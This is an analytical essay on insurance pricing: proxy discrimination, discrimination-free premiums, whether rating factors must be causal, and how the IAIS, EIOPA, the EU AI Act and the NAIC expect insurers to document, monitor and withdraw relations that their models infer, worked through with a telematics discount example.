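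### Engine size and body size

The complaint that credit scores stand in for race is about proxy variables. A proxy is a permitted variable that carries information about another variable that the insurer doesn't observe or may not use. Proxy discrimination occurs when a model uses permitted variables to infer a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, and sets prices accordingly. It can happen unintentionally, and removing the protected characteristic from the data doesn't prevent it.

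European insurers faced this question after the Test-Achats judgment of 1 March 2011. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums if statistics supported the difference. The exemption ended for new contracts on 21 December 2012. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) allow factors that are correlated with sex as long as they are "true risk factors in their own right". Motor insurers may therefore price on engine size, even if men tend to drive more powerful cars, but not on a driver's height or weight.

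Suppose men cost a motor insurer €300 a year and women €200, whatever their height, and 80% of tall customers but only 20% of short ones are men. An insurer that uses height but ignores sex will charge tall customers 0.8 × €300 + 0.2 × €200 = €280 and short ones €220. A tall woman then pays €60 more than a short woman with the same risk, only because tall customers are more often men.

Engine size is different in this second invented portfolio, where half of the customers are men and half of the cars are powerful:

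| | Small car | Powerful car |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims, women | €180 | €270 |
| Expected claims, men | €240 | €360 |
| Share of men among the drivers | 20% | 80% |
| Premium that ignores sex | €192 | €342 |

Engine size is only partly a proxy for the driver's sex. Powerful cars cost more in claims even among drivers of the same sex, by €90 for women and €120 for men. The premium difference of €150 is larger than both because it also partly reflects the driver's sex.

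The Commission's phrase can mean either that a factor still predicts claims among people of the same sex or that it causes claims. Insurers can test the first meaning with a table like this one. The second is harder to test, because people who like driving fast may choose powerful cars and would have more accidents in any car. The Commission doesn't ask insurers to rule this out for engine size, so its example fits the first meaning better. However, the contrast it draws between engine size and body size is easier to accept because it is easy to see how a powerful engine might contribute to an accident.

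### The discrimination-free premium

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, define direct and indirect discrimination mathematically and propose a premium that avoids both. Let μ(x, d) be the expected claims of a customer with permitted characteristics x and protected characteristic d. A premium that ignores the protected characteristic is then:

μ(x) = Σ_d μ(x, d) × P(D = d | X = x)

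The last term is the problem, as the same researchers explain in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022). It is the probability that someone with these permitted characteristics belongs to each protected group, so the premium depends on an inference about the group. The discrimination-free premium replaces this probability with one that is the same for everybody:

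h*(x) = Σ_d μ(x, d) × P*(D = d)

The most natural choice for P* is each group's share of the whole portfolio, according to *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022). In the example, this is 50% men and 50% women. The powerful car then costs 0.5 × €270 + 0.5 × €360 = €315, and the small car €210. The difference between the cars shrinks from €150 to €105, the average of the differences for women and men. In the height example, the same formula gives everyone a price of €250.

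The insurer needs to know its customers' sex to calculate μ(x, d), even though their premiums won't depend on their sex. The Commission's guidelines let insurers keep collecting this information for purposes such as internal risk assessment. An insurer with no data on its customers' ethnicity would have to obtain or estimate it before using the formula for ethnicity. The formula also requires overlap, which in this example means enough women with powerful cars and enough men with small ones.

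The formula's two new premiums average only €262.50, while claims average €267. The insurer can close this gap by using 56% men instead of 50% for P*, which gives premiums of €213.60 and €320.40. But drivers of powerful cars still pay less than the €342 they cost, and drivers of small cars pay more than their €192. A competitor that ignored sex without using the formula could charge €192 for small cars and take those customers. The insurer would keep the drivers who cost more than they pay, unless the law made every insurer use the formula.

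Another approach is to require some form of equality between groups. Hardy (2023), in *Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, lists demographic parity as a possible criterion, which requires premiums to have the same distribution in every protected group. The *Discussion* paper tests this criterion on a simple model in which expected claims equal a permitted variable, X₁, and a second permitted variable, X₂, affects only how much claims vary. A premium of X₁ fails the test because X₁ has a correlation of 0.1 with the protected characteristic in this portfolio. Yet the premium seems unobjectionable, since the protected characteristic adds no information about claims once the insurer knows X₁ and X₂. An insurer whose customers showed no such correlation could charge the same premium.

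The first insurer could satisfy the criterion without charging everybody the same price, although Lindholm and colleagues conclude otherwise. X₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with the protected characteristic, so a price of 0.99 X₁ − 0.11 X₂ cancels the two factors' correlations with that characteristic, while keeping almost 99% of the variation in expected claims that X₁ explains. But the insurer would then achieve parity by charging people partly according to X₂, which has no effect on their expected claims, and this is what people who want causal factors object to.

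### Can the formula be read causally?

The discrimination-free premium closely resembles the adjustment formula used for the telematics device, with the car in place of the device and sex in place of carefulness. If sex were the only confounder, giving every customer a powerful car would result in an average cost of €315 per customer. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* accepts a causal justification of the formula only if claims follow a certain causal relationship.

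That condition is hard to meet, because a liking for speed could influence both the choice of car and the number of accidents among drivers of the same sex, and the formula doesn't adjust for it. The €105 difference would then overstate the engine's effect. The premium would still be set without inferring anyone's sex, so it can serve its purpose without measuring a causal effect. Using 56% men for P* moves the premium further from a causal quantity, since the 56% comes from balancing the insurer's budget and not from the mix of customers.

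*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* describes the premium as removing both the direct and the indirect causal effects of sensitive attributes. That claim is too strong if "indirect" has its usual causal meaning. With the 50% weights, men in the example pay an average of 0.8 × €315 + 0.2 × €210 = €294, and women pay €231. If being a man leads people to buy powerful cars and powerful cars lead to claims, part of this €63 difference is an indirect effect of sex that the formula does not remove.

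Whether it should do so is partly a moral question. Many people would accept higher premiums for men who choose powerful cars. They may feel differently about a credit score if lenders have lowered an ethnic group's scores by treating it badly. The formula would keep whatever the score predicts within each group, however the scores came about. *A Discrimination-Free Premium under a Causal Framework* (Araiza Iturria, Hardy and Marriott, 2024) uses causal diagrams and the social context to assess when the formula is appropriate, including in a health insurance example. This approach at least makes an insurer state which path from the protected characteristic to the premium it regards as acceptable.

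### Which uses need a causal claim

Whether a factor must be a cause depends on what the insurer does with it:

| Use | What the insurer needs to show |
|---|---|
| Price existing kinds of customer | The factor still predicts claims on recent data |
| Price on something customers can cheaply change | Premiums will still cover claims after they change it |
| Use a factor correlated with a protected characteristic | It predicts claims within each protected group, and the law allows it |
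| Reward or recommend a change in order to reduce claims | The change reduces claims |
| Impose a device or condition on everyone and lower the price | The device or condition reduces claims across the whole portfolio |

Only the last two always require a causal claim. An insurer can price on credit scores, where the law permits, without believing that debt causes accidents. But the score may become less predictive if customers pay off a card just to get a lower premium.

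For the other uses, a correlation is enough only if the insurer can notice when it fails. The Actuarial Standards Board asks actuaries who review an existing system to evaluate emerging experience, where appropriate, and decide whether the system needs significant change. This is easier for large insurers. An insurer with 5,000 policies a year would need eight years of claims after the job losses to reach the 40,000 policy years in the credit example. It would have to pool its data with other insurers or know enough about why the factor predicts claims to recognise a dangerous change before it shows up in the claims.

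## Who must document, challenge and withdraw an inferred relation

Often only a few employees know why a factor predicts claims, and that knowledge is lost when they leave. An actuary at the telematics insurer may know that careful drivers are the ones who order the device. Three years later, a colleague who wants to fit one to every car sees only that the tariff multiplies claim frequency by 0.64 for cars with the device. To catch the mistake in time, the insurer needs a written account of what the 0.64 depends on and someone with the authority to stop the plan.

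### What the IAIS asks for

In paragraph 85 of its paper, the IAIS asks insurers to "regularly extract and document" the inferences, including causal ones, that an AI system implies in "certain high-risk AI use cases". The documents should be clear enough to support a rational explanation and to let people dispute whether the relations fit the insurer's expectations and strategy. They should also help senior managers and underwriters judge whether decisions reflect risk and comply with the law. Under paragraph 86, insurers also need policies to stop customer data from causing unlawful discrimination, and should think carefully before using proxy variables.

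None of this creates a new requirement. The IAIS sets the Insurance Core Principles, which are global standards, and an application paper only advises supervisors on how to apply them. Paragraph 85 is based on principle 19.12.7, under which supervisors should not allow uses of customer information that result in unfair treatment. An insurer can't breach paragraph 85 itself, but its supervisor may well ask why it ignored the advice.

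The IAIS doesn't define a high-risk use, but it lists criteria for identifying one. They include whether the system influences underwriting or claims, how many customers it could harm, whether the law requires people to buy the cover, and how much a failure would cost the insurer. Motor pricing meets several of these criteria.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

The IAIS's *Draft Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2024) covered inferred relations in paragraphs 83 to 85. The IAIS has published the final paper, the comments and its replies on its website, so anyone can trace the changes from the draft.

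| Subject | Draft, November 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who should document inferences | Insurers in general ("it is important that") | Insurers with certain high-risk AI uses ("should") |
| Status of inferences | No statement | They "are not facts" |
| Purpose of the documents | Challenge and discussion | The same, plus rational explanations |
| Standard for decisions | Non-discrimination laws and ethical considerations | Legal and regulatory obligations |
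| Robustness tests | Insurers "should" consider them | Insurers "may wish to" consider them |

The final text asks fewer insurers to document inferences but asks them more firmly. For the robustness tests, the wording became weaker.

The statement that inferences aren't facts came from ForHumanity, an organisation that promotes independent audits of AI. According to the IAIS record of the consultation, ForHumanity made the same point about the chapter on robustness, but the IAIS added it only to the passage on causal relations in the chapter on fairness. ForHumanity also wanted consumers to confirm any inference that affects them, but the final text doesn't include that.

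The Institute of International Finance (IIF), which represents financial firms, objected most strongly. It argued that some AI systems may not be transparent enough for anyone to extract their inferences, and that phrases such as "effective challenge" were too vague. It also feared that the advice on proxy variables would lead some supervisors to ban these variables without good reason. It wanted the section rethought or removed. The IAIS replied that it was making recommendations, not setting requirements, and kept the section.

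The IIF is right about extraction, though in a narrower sense than it claimed. An insurer can nearly always find out, at least approximately, how a model's predictions respond to a factor. But explanation tools don't show whether claims would respond the same way if someone changed the factor. A person has to supply that part of the document, which the IAIS doesn't mention.

The American Academy of Actuaries objected that the section seemed to advocate causation in countries that may require only correlation. The IAIS answered that its text distinguishes the two well enough, and made no edits. That reply is fair, since an insurer can document a relation as only a correlation, but the IAIS could usefully have specified which uses need a causal claim. An underwriter who reads "implied causal relationships" could easily conclude that every rating factor needs one.

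None of the replies on this section explains why the IAIS limited the documentation to high-risk uses. The change fits its general response to complaints about cost, which was to put more emphasis on proportionality, the principle that effort should match risk.

The final wording is also unclear about older models. Paragraph 84 covers inferences from both AI and non-AI models, but the documentation request in paragraph 85 covers only AI systems. The telematics insurer should document the device relation if it uses boosted trees, but it may conclude that it needn't if it uses a GLM, even though both models would lead it to the same €300 premium and the same loss. The better rule here is the IAIS's suggestion, elsewhere in the paper, that insurers consider whether the risks it describes are also present in models that don't count as AI.

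### Would the nine robustness tests catch the mistake?

Paragraph 57 lists nine kinds of test that insurers may wish to use. None is specifically about causation. This is what each would probably contribute if the telematics insurer ran it before fitting the device to every car:

| Test | Likely result for the telematics plan |
|---|---|
| Data kept out of training | Pass, because those drivers also chose for themselves |
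| Comparison with other models | Pass, if the other models use the same records |
| Small changes to inputs | Shows how the prediction responds, but not how claims would |
| Invalid inputs | No help, because the inputs are valid |
| Stress test | Could expose the loss if the insurer includes its own plan |
| Diverse data | Could reveal the difference between agents and website |
| Rare cases | Little help, because these are ordinary drivers |
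| Monitoring for concept drift | Reveals the problem after launch, when claims arrive |
| Compatibility with other systems | No help |

So two of the nine could catch the mistake early, but only if somebody already suspects it. The IAIS describes a stress test as a test under "high workloads, data spikes or sudden changes", which many readers will think refers to computing capacity. In its draft, the IAIS asked insurers to ensure that a system works well in different geographies and scenarios. In the final version, it asks only for tests on diverse data sets, which makes a comparison of sales channels less likely.

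The IAIS counts any change in the data as concept drift and recommends regular retraining. An insurer that monitors its model on this basis may retrain when only its customer mix has changed, or overlook that its own discount caused a change in the data.

Paragraph 58 contains the more useful suggestion that insurers could define their expected outcomes before seeing the results. The test plan for the telematics discount relied on this, because an insurer that has already announced a €100 price cut will be tempted to explain away a failed test.

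### Should the check move to the robustness assessment?

The main argument for moving it is that fairness reviewers look for the wrong kind of problem. They would ask whether the telematics discount reflects risk and whether it treats protected groups unlawfully. The discount could pass both tests and still lose €1 million when the insurer extends it to everyone. The IAIS itself warns that insurers may charge too little to cover claims if a pricing model fails to adapt to a changing market. People who test robustness look for this risk, and they usually have the claims data to assess it.

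Moving the check to the robustness chapter could also weaken it, because paragraph 85 uses "should" and that chapter mostly uses "may wish to". The IAIS softened the chapter after the IIF counted nine uses of "should" in two paragraphs. Fairness reviewers would also lose a document they need, because a relation can be causal and stable but still illegal to use.

Including causation in a list of tests may also give false comfort. Somebody will want to record a pass or a fail, but for most relations the accurate entry would be that the insurer doesn't know.

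GFIA, the insurers' global federation, warned in *AI supervision of the insurance industry must be 'balanced and proportionate'* (2025) that overly prescriptive guidance could quickly become obsolete. The World Federation of Insurance Intermediaries told the IAIS that many intermediaries worldwide are micro, small or medium-sized companies and that developing, using and supervising AI is expensive.

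The time needed for documentation depends mostly on how many relations need a full record. Suppose a full record takes five working days and a one-line entry takes an hour. Full records for all 40 factors in a tariff would take 200 days. If the insurer uses only three of those factors to reward, recommend or impose something, full records for those three and one-line entries for the rest would take about 20 days.

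It is probably best to leave paragraph 85 where it is and add a tenth test to paragraph 57. Before acting on a relation, an insurer would calculate what happens if the relation isn't causal at all. For the telematics plan, this calculation takes an afternoon and gives a loss ratio of 93%. The test doesn't require proof of causation, so it avoids most of the actuaries' objection. Both teams could then use one record, which is simpler than keeping separate documents on fairness and robustness that may contradict each other.

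### European and American rules

European motor and home insurers have had guidance since August 2025, when EIOPA published its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management*. It tells national supervisors how to apply existing insurance law to AI and, like the IAIS paper, sets no new requirements. One of its six areas combines accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Linklaters' *EU insurance supervisor guides firms on managing AI risks* summarises this area as defining the levels a system should meet and measuring its performance. The telematics insurer could comply by setting a limit for prediction errors on held-out data, which its model would meet.

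GLMs may fall outside the Opinion. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *AAE Note on EIOPA’s Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) points out that EIOPA cites guidelines that exclude linear and logistic regression from the definition of AI. The association wants EIOPA to confirm that the definition also excludes GLMs, to avoid unnecessary compliance work. That exclusion would be reasonable for rules about opaque algorithms, but it makes little sense for rules about inferred relations, because people can easily mistake a GLM's coefficients for causal effects even though the coefficients are easy to read.

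The EU's AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties apply only to uses it classifies as high-risk. In insurance, these are risk assessment and pricing for individuals seeking life or health cover. Article 15, which doesn't mention causation, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must also cope as well as possible with errors and faults, for example through backup plans.

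These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date applies to life and health pricing.

EIOPA (2025) excluded high-risk systems from its Opinion to avoid overlap with the AI Act, but the Act's duties for those systems are delayed until December 2027. Until then, neither the Opinion nor those duties apply to a model that prices life insurance, although the Opinion applies to one that prices bicycle insurance. Insurance law still applies to both models. A life insurer that wants guidance on inferred relations now can use the IAIS paper, which covers all lines of business.

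The two meanings of "high-risk" add to the confusion. Motor pricing may well be high-risk by the IAIS criteria, but it isn't under the AI Act. Insurance Europe, the insurers' federation, complained about a similar problem in EIOPA's draft Opinion, which listed records for high-risk uses even though it wasn't supposed to cover those uses.

In December 2023, US state regulators adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). It takes effect in a state only when that state's regulator issues it. According to the IAIS's summary, an insurer's controls should match the risk to consumers and help it comply with laws on unfair trade practices. The bulletin therefore focuses on harm to customers, as does the IAIS passage on causal relations. A discount that is too generous harms the insurer first, and harms customers only when prices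 rise later.

The NAIC planned to pilot an AI Systems Evaluation Tool in 2026, a set of questions state examiners can ask insurers about their use of AI, governance and high-risk models. Examiners will find a problem like the one in the telematics plan only if they ask how the insurer knows that the device reduces claims.

### A record for the telematics discount

An annex to the IAIS paper lists eleven kinds of record for high-risk AI systems, partly based on the work of EIOPA's expert group. They include the reasons for choosing an algorithm, the training data and even the random seeds. None is specifically for the relations a model has learned, or for what the insurer will do if one of them fails. The telematics insurer could add an entry like this for the customers it has through agents:

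| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Drivers who choose the device file fewer claims than drivers who don't. We don't know how many claims the device prevents, if any. |
| Evidence | 300 claims from 4,000 drivers with a device and 700 from 6,000 without. Multiplier 0.64 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.73), similar in three successive years. Later device users already had fewer claims before the device was available. |
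| Assumptions | Drivers decide for themselves, for similar reasons as before. The discount and the device stay the same. |
| Use | Voluntary discount: pure premium of €300 with the device and €467 without. Not for driving advice, compulsory devices or website customers. |
| Owner | Head of motor pricing |
| Challenger | An actuary outside the pricing team, who can suspend the discount for new policies |
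| Monitoring triggers | More than 50% of drivers have the device. Or 96 or more claims in a quarter from 4,000 device users. Or someone proposes a new use or changes the offer. |
| Fallback price | Pure premium of €400 for everyone |

The second sentence of the claim matters most because, without it, a later reader would see strong evidence, a narrow interval and three stable years, and might reasonably conclude that the device works.

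The owner of an inferred relation is the person who decides how to use it. The IAIS notes that a data scientist may be responsible for a system at first, and the business later. Here the business should be responsible from the start, because the model's prediction was correct and the danger comes from the discount.

The IAIS recommends that people who oversee a system be independent of those who developed it. The Actuarial Association of Europe welcomes EIOPA's explicit reference to the actuarial function, which already gives an opinion on an insurer's overall underwriting policy. An actuary from that function would be well suited to challenge an inferred relation, provided she didn't build the model.

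She also needs the power to act. Paragraph 85 calls for "effective challenge" but doesn't cover what happens when a challenge succeeds. The head of pricing will often have a reason to wait, since the discount sells policies and next quarter's claims may look better. The insurer can make the fallback price the default, so that it takes effect ten working days after a trigger unless the risk committee writes down why it shouldn't.

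### Choosing the triggers

The number of drivers with a device is the most useful warning sign because the insurer knows it immediately. To be safe, assume that the device prevents no claims. The average cost then stays at €400 per driver, whoever has a device. If s is the share of drivers who have one and the insurer aims for a loss ratio of 70%, the actual ratio is:

loss ratio = 70% × 400 / (300 × s + 467 × (1 − s))

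This gives 70% at the present share of 40%, 73% at a share of 50%, and 75% at 56%. The insurer loses money above 75%, so a trigger at a 50% share leaves it some time to react. A sudden rise in take-up also suggests that drivers are now choosing the device for different reasons, which would violate an assumption in the record.

Claims are a slower signal. At an annual claim frequency of 7.5%, the 4,000 device users should file about 75 claims per quarter. Dividing a 5% annual false-alarm risk among four quarterly checks puts the limit at 96 claims. If the frequency rose to 10%, a single check would detect the increase about two times in three.

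A quarterly check would usually miss a smaller rise. Suppose another 1,000 average drivers order the device. Claim frequency among the 5,000 users is then 8.3%, and they file about 104 claims per quarter. The limit for this larger group is 117, so the check would raise the alarm only about one time in nine. The insurer would already have noticed the 50% share.

A claims alarm may also be unrelated to the device. After an icy winter, claims will also rise among drivers without the device. The insurer then has to raise its prices, but it has no reason to withdraw the discount. The challenger should therefore compare claims from drivers with and without the device, allowing for late-reported claims, before deciding what has failed.

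The guidance doesn't include such limits. The International Actuarial Association asked for specific measures insurers could use to track robustness, and the IAIS answered that this was too detailed for its paper. The answer is defensible, because a limit of 96 claims makes sense only for a group of this size. But the method for setting a limit would apply to every insurer, and the IAIS could have included one example.

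### What the fallback price can and can't do

The IAIS suggests that insurers consider "kill switches", which stop an AI system under conditions set in advance. A motor insurer must still quote prices after stopping the system, so it needs a fallback price. If it charges everyone €400, premiums cover claims however many drivers have a device, because the price no longer depends on who has one.

The switch takes time because drivers with annual policies keep their discount until renewal. If renewals are spread evenly over the year, the average policy has six months left. At a 50% share, the insurer collects about €167,000 a year less than it needs in pure premium, so the delay would cost it about €83,000. This is another reason to set the trigger below the break-even point.

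The fallback would also raise the pure premium for drivers who chose the device from €300 to €400, even though they do claim less. If 1,000 of the original 4,000 left for a competitor, the remaining 9,000 customers would cost an average of €411, and €400 would be too low. The fallback works as an emergency price for some months while the insurer finds out what changed, but probably not as a permanent tariff.

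Where the law requires insurers to file their tariffs, the insurer should prepare the filing for the fallback price along with the original filing. In Britain, the switch to the fallback price would also have to comply with the FCA's cap on renewal prices.

### Models from vendors

Many insurers buy their driving scores, credit scores and fraud models. The vendor may have trained the model on drivers the insurer has never seen, and may treat its methods as trade secrets. The IAIS still expects the same level of oversight as for a model the insurer developed itself. The Actuarial Association of Europe reports that, under EIOPA's Opinion, the insurer likewise remains responsible. Where a vendor's intellectual property limits what the insurer can see, EIOPA suggests additional controls to compensate.

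Insurers objected to this in the consultation. The General Insurance Association of Japan wrote that it would sometimes be difficult in practice to get vendors to disclose their data sources, and that demanding this information for every system would make insurers less competitive. It wanted supervisors only to encourage insurers to track data sources. The IAIS refused because the change would weaken the paragraph. The IIF called equal oversight unrealistic and preferred the NAIC's bulletin, which it described as focusing on due diligence and contractual rights.

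For inferred relations, the contract with the vendor matters more than access to the code. The IAIS suggests clauses on training data sources, independent audits, performance monitoring and the process for updates. The telematics insurer would also need the vendor to disclose whether the drivers in its data had chosen to be monitored, since without this the insurer can't fill in the assumptions in its record. The vendor should also give notice before it changes the score and supply the old and new versions together for a while.

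A vendor's update to a score can invalidate a relation overnight. Suppose the insurer gives its discount to drivers with a "good" score instead of drivers with a device, and the numbers are otherwise the same: 4,000 drivers have a good score and a 7.5% claim frequency. The vendor then relaxes its definition, and 1,000 average drivers from the other group qualify. Claim frequency among drivers with a good score rises to 8.3%, and the insurer again collects about €167,000 a year too little, even though nobody drives differently and the insurer hasn't changed its tariff or gained any customers. If the insurer kept both versions of the score, it would see the extra 1,000 drivers on the first day.

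If the vendor refuses such terms, the insurer can still compare the score with its own claims, by year and by sales channel. That comparison may be enough to justify using the score for pricing with a monitoring trigger, but not to justify telling customers that a better score will make them safer, because the insurer doesn't know which habits improve the score or whether they prevent accidents.

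Outside evidence can sometimes replace what the vendor won't disclose. In its comments, the NAIC described neural networks that score the condition of roofs from aerial photographs. Homeowners can't take such photographs, so they can't easily contest a bad score, but they could send in a roof inspector's report. The NAIC wanted customers to have the right to supply a reasonable alternative like this. The IAIS agreed that customers face this difficulty, but the final text doesn't include the proposed wording.

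Such reports would also help the insurer. If inspectors checked 300 randomly chosen roofs and agreed with the score on 90% of them, the 95% interval for agreement would be about 87% to 93%. The insurer would then know that the score mostly measures roof condition and not, say, the age of the neighbourhood. An inspector can also explain how a damaged roof lets in water, which supports a causal claim better than the vendor's brochure does.

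Errors are harder to notice when insurers use the same vendor. The IAIS worries that an outage at one provider could affect many insurers at once and asks them to plan for a switch to other systems or manual work. A wrong relation can spread the same way. If five competitors buy the same driving score, their prices will look reassuringly similar. An insurer that withdraws the relation and copies a competitor's tariff as a fallback may then adopt it again.
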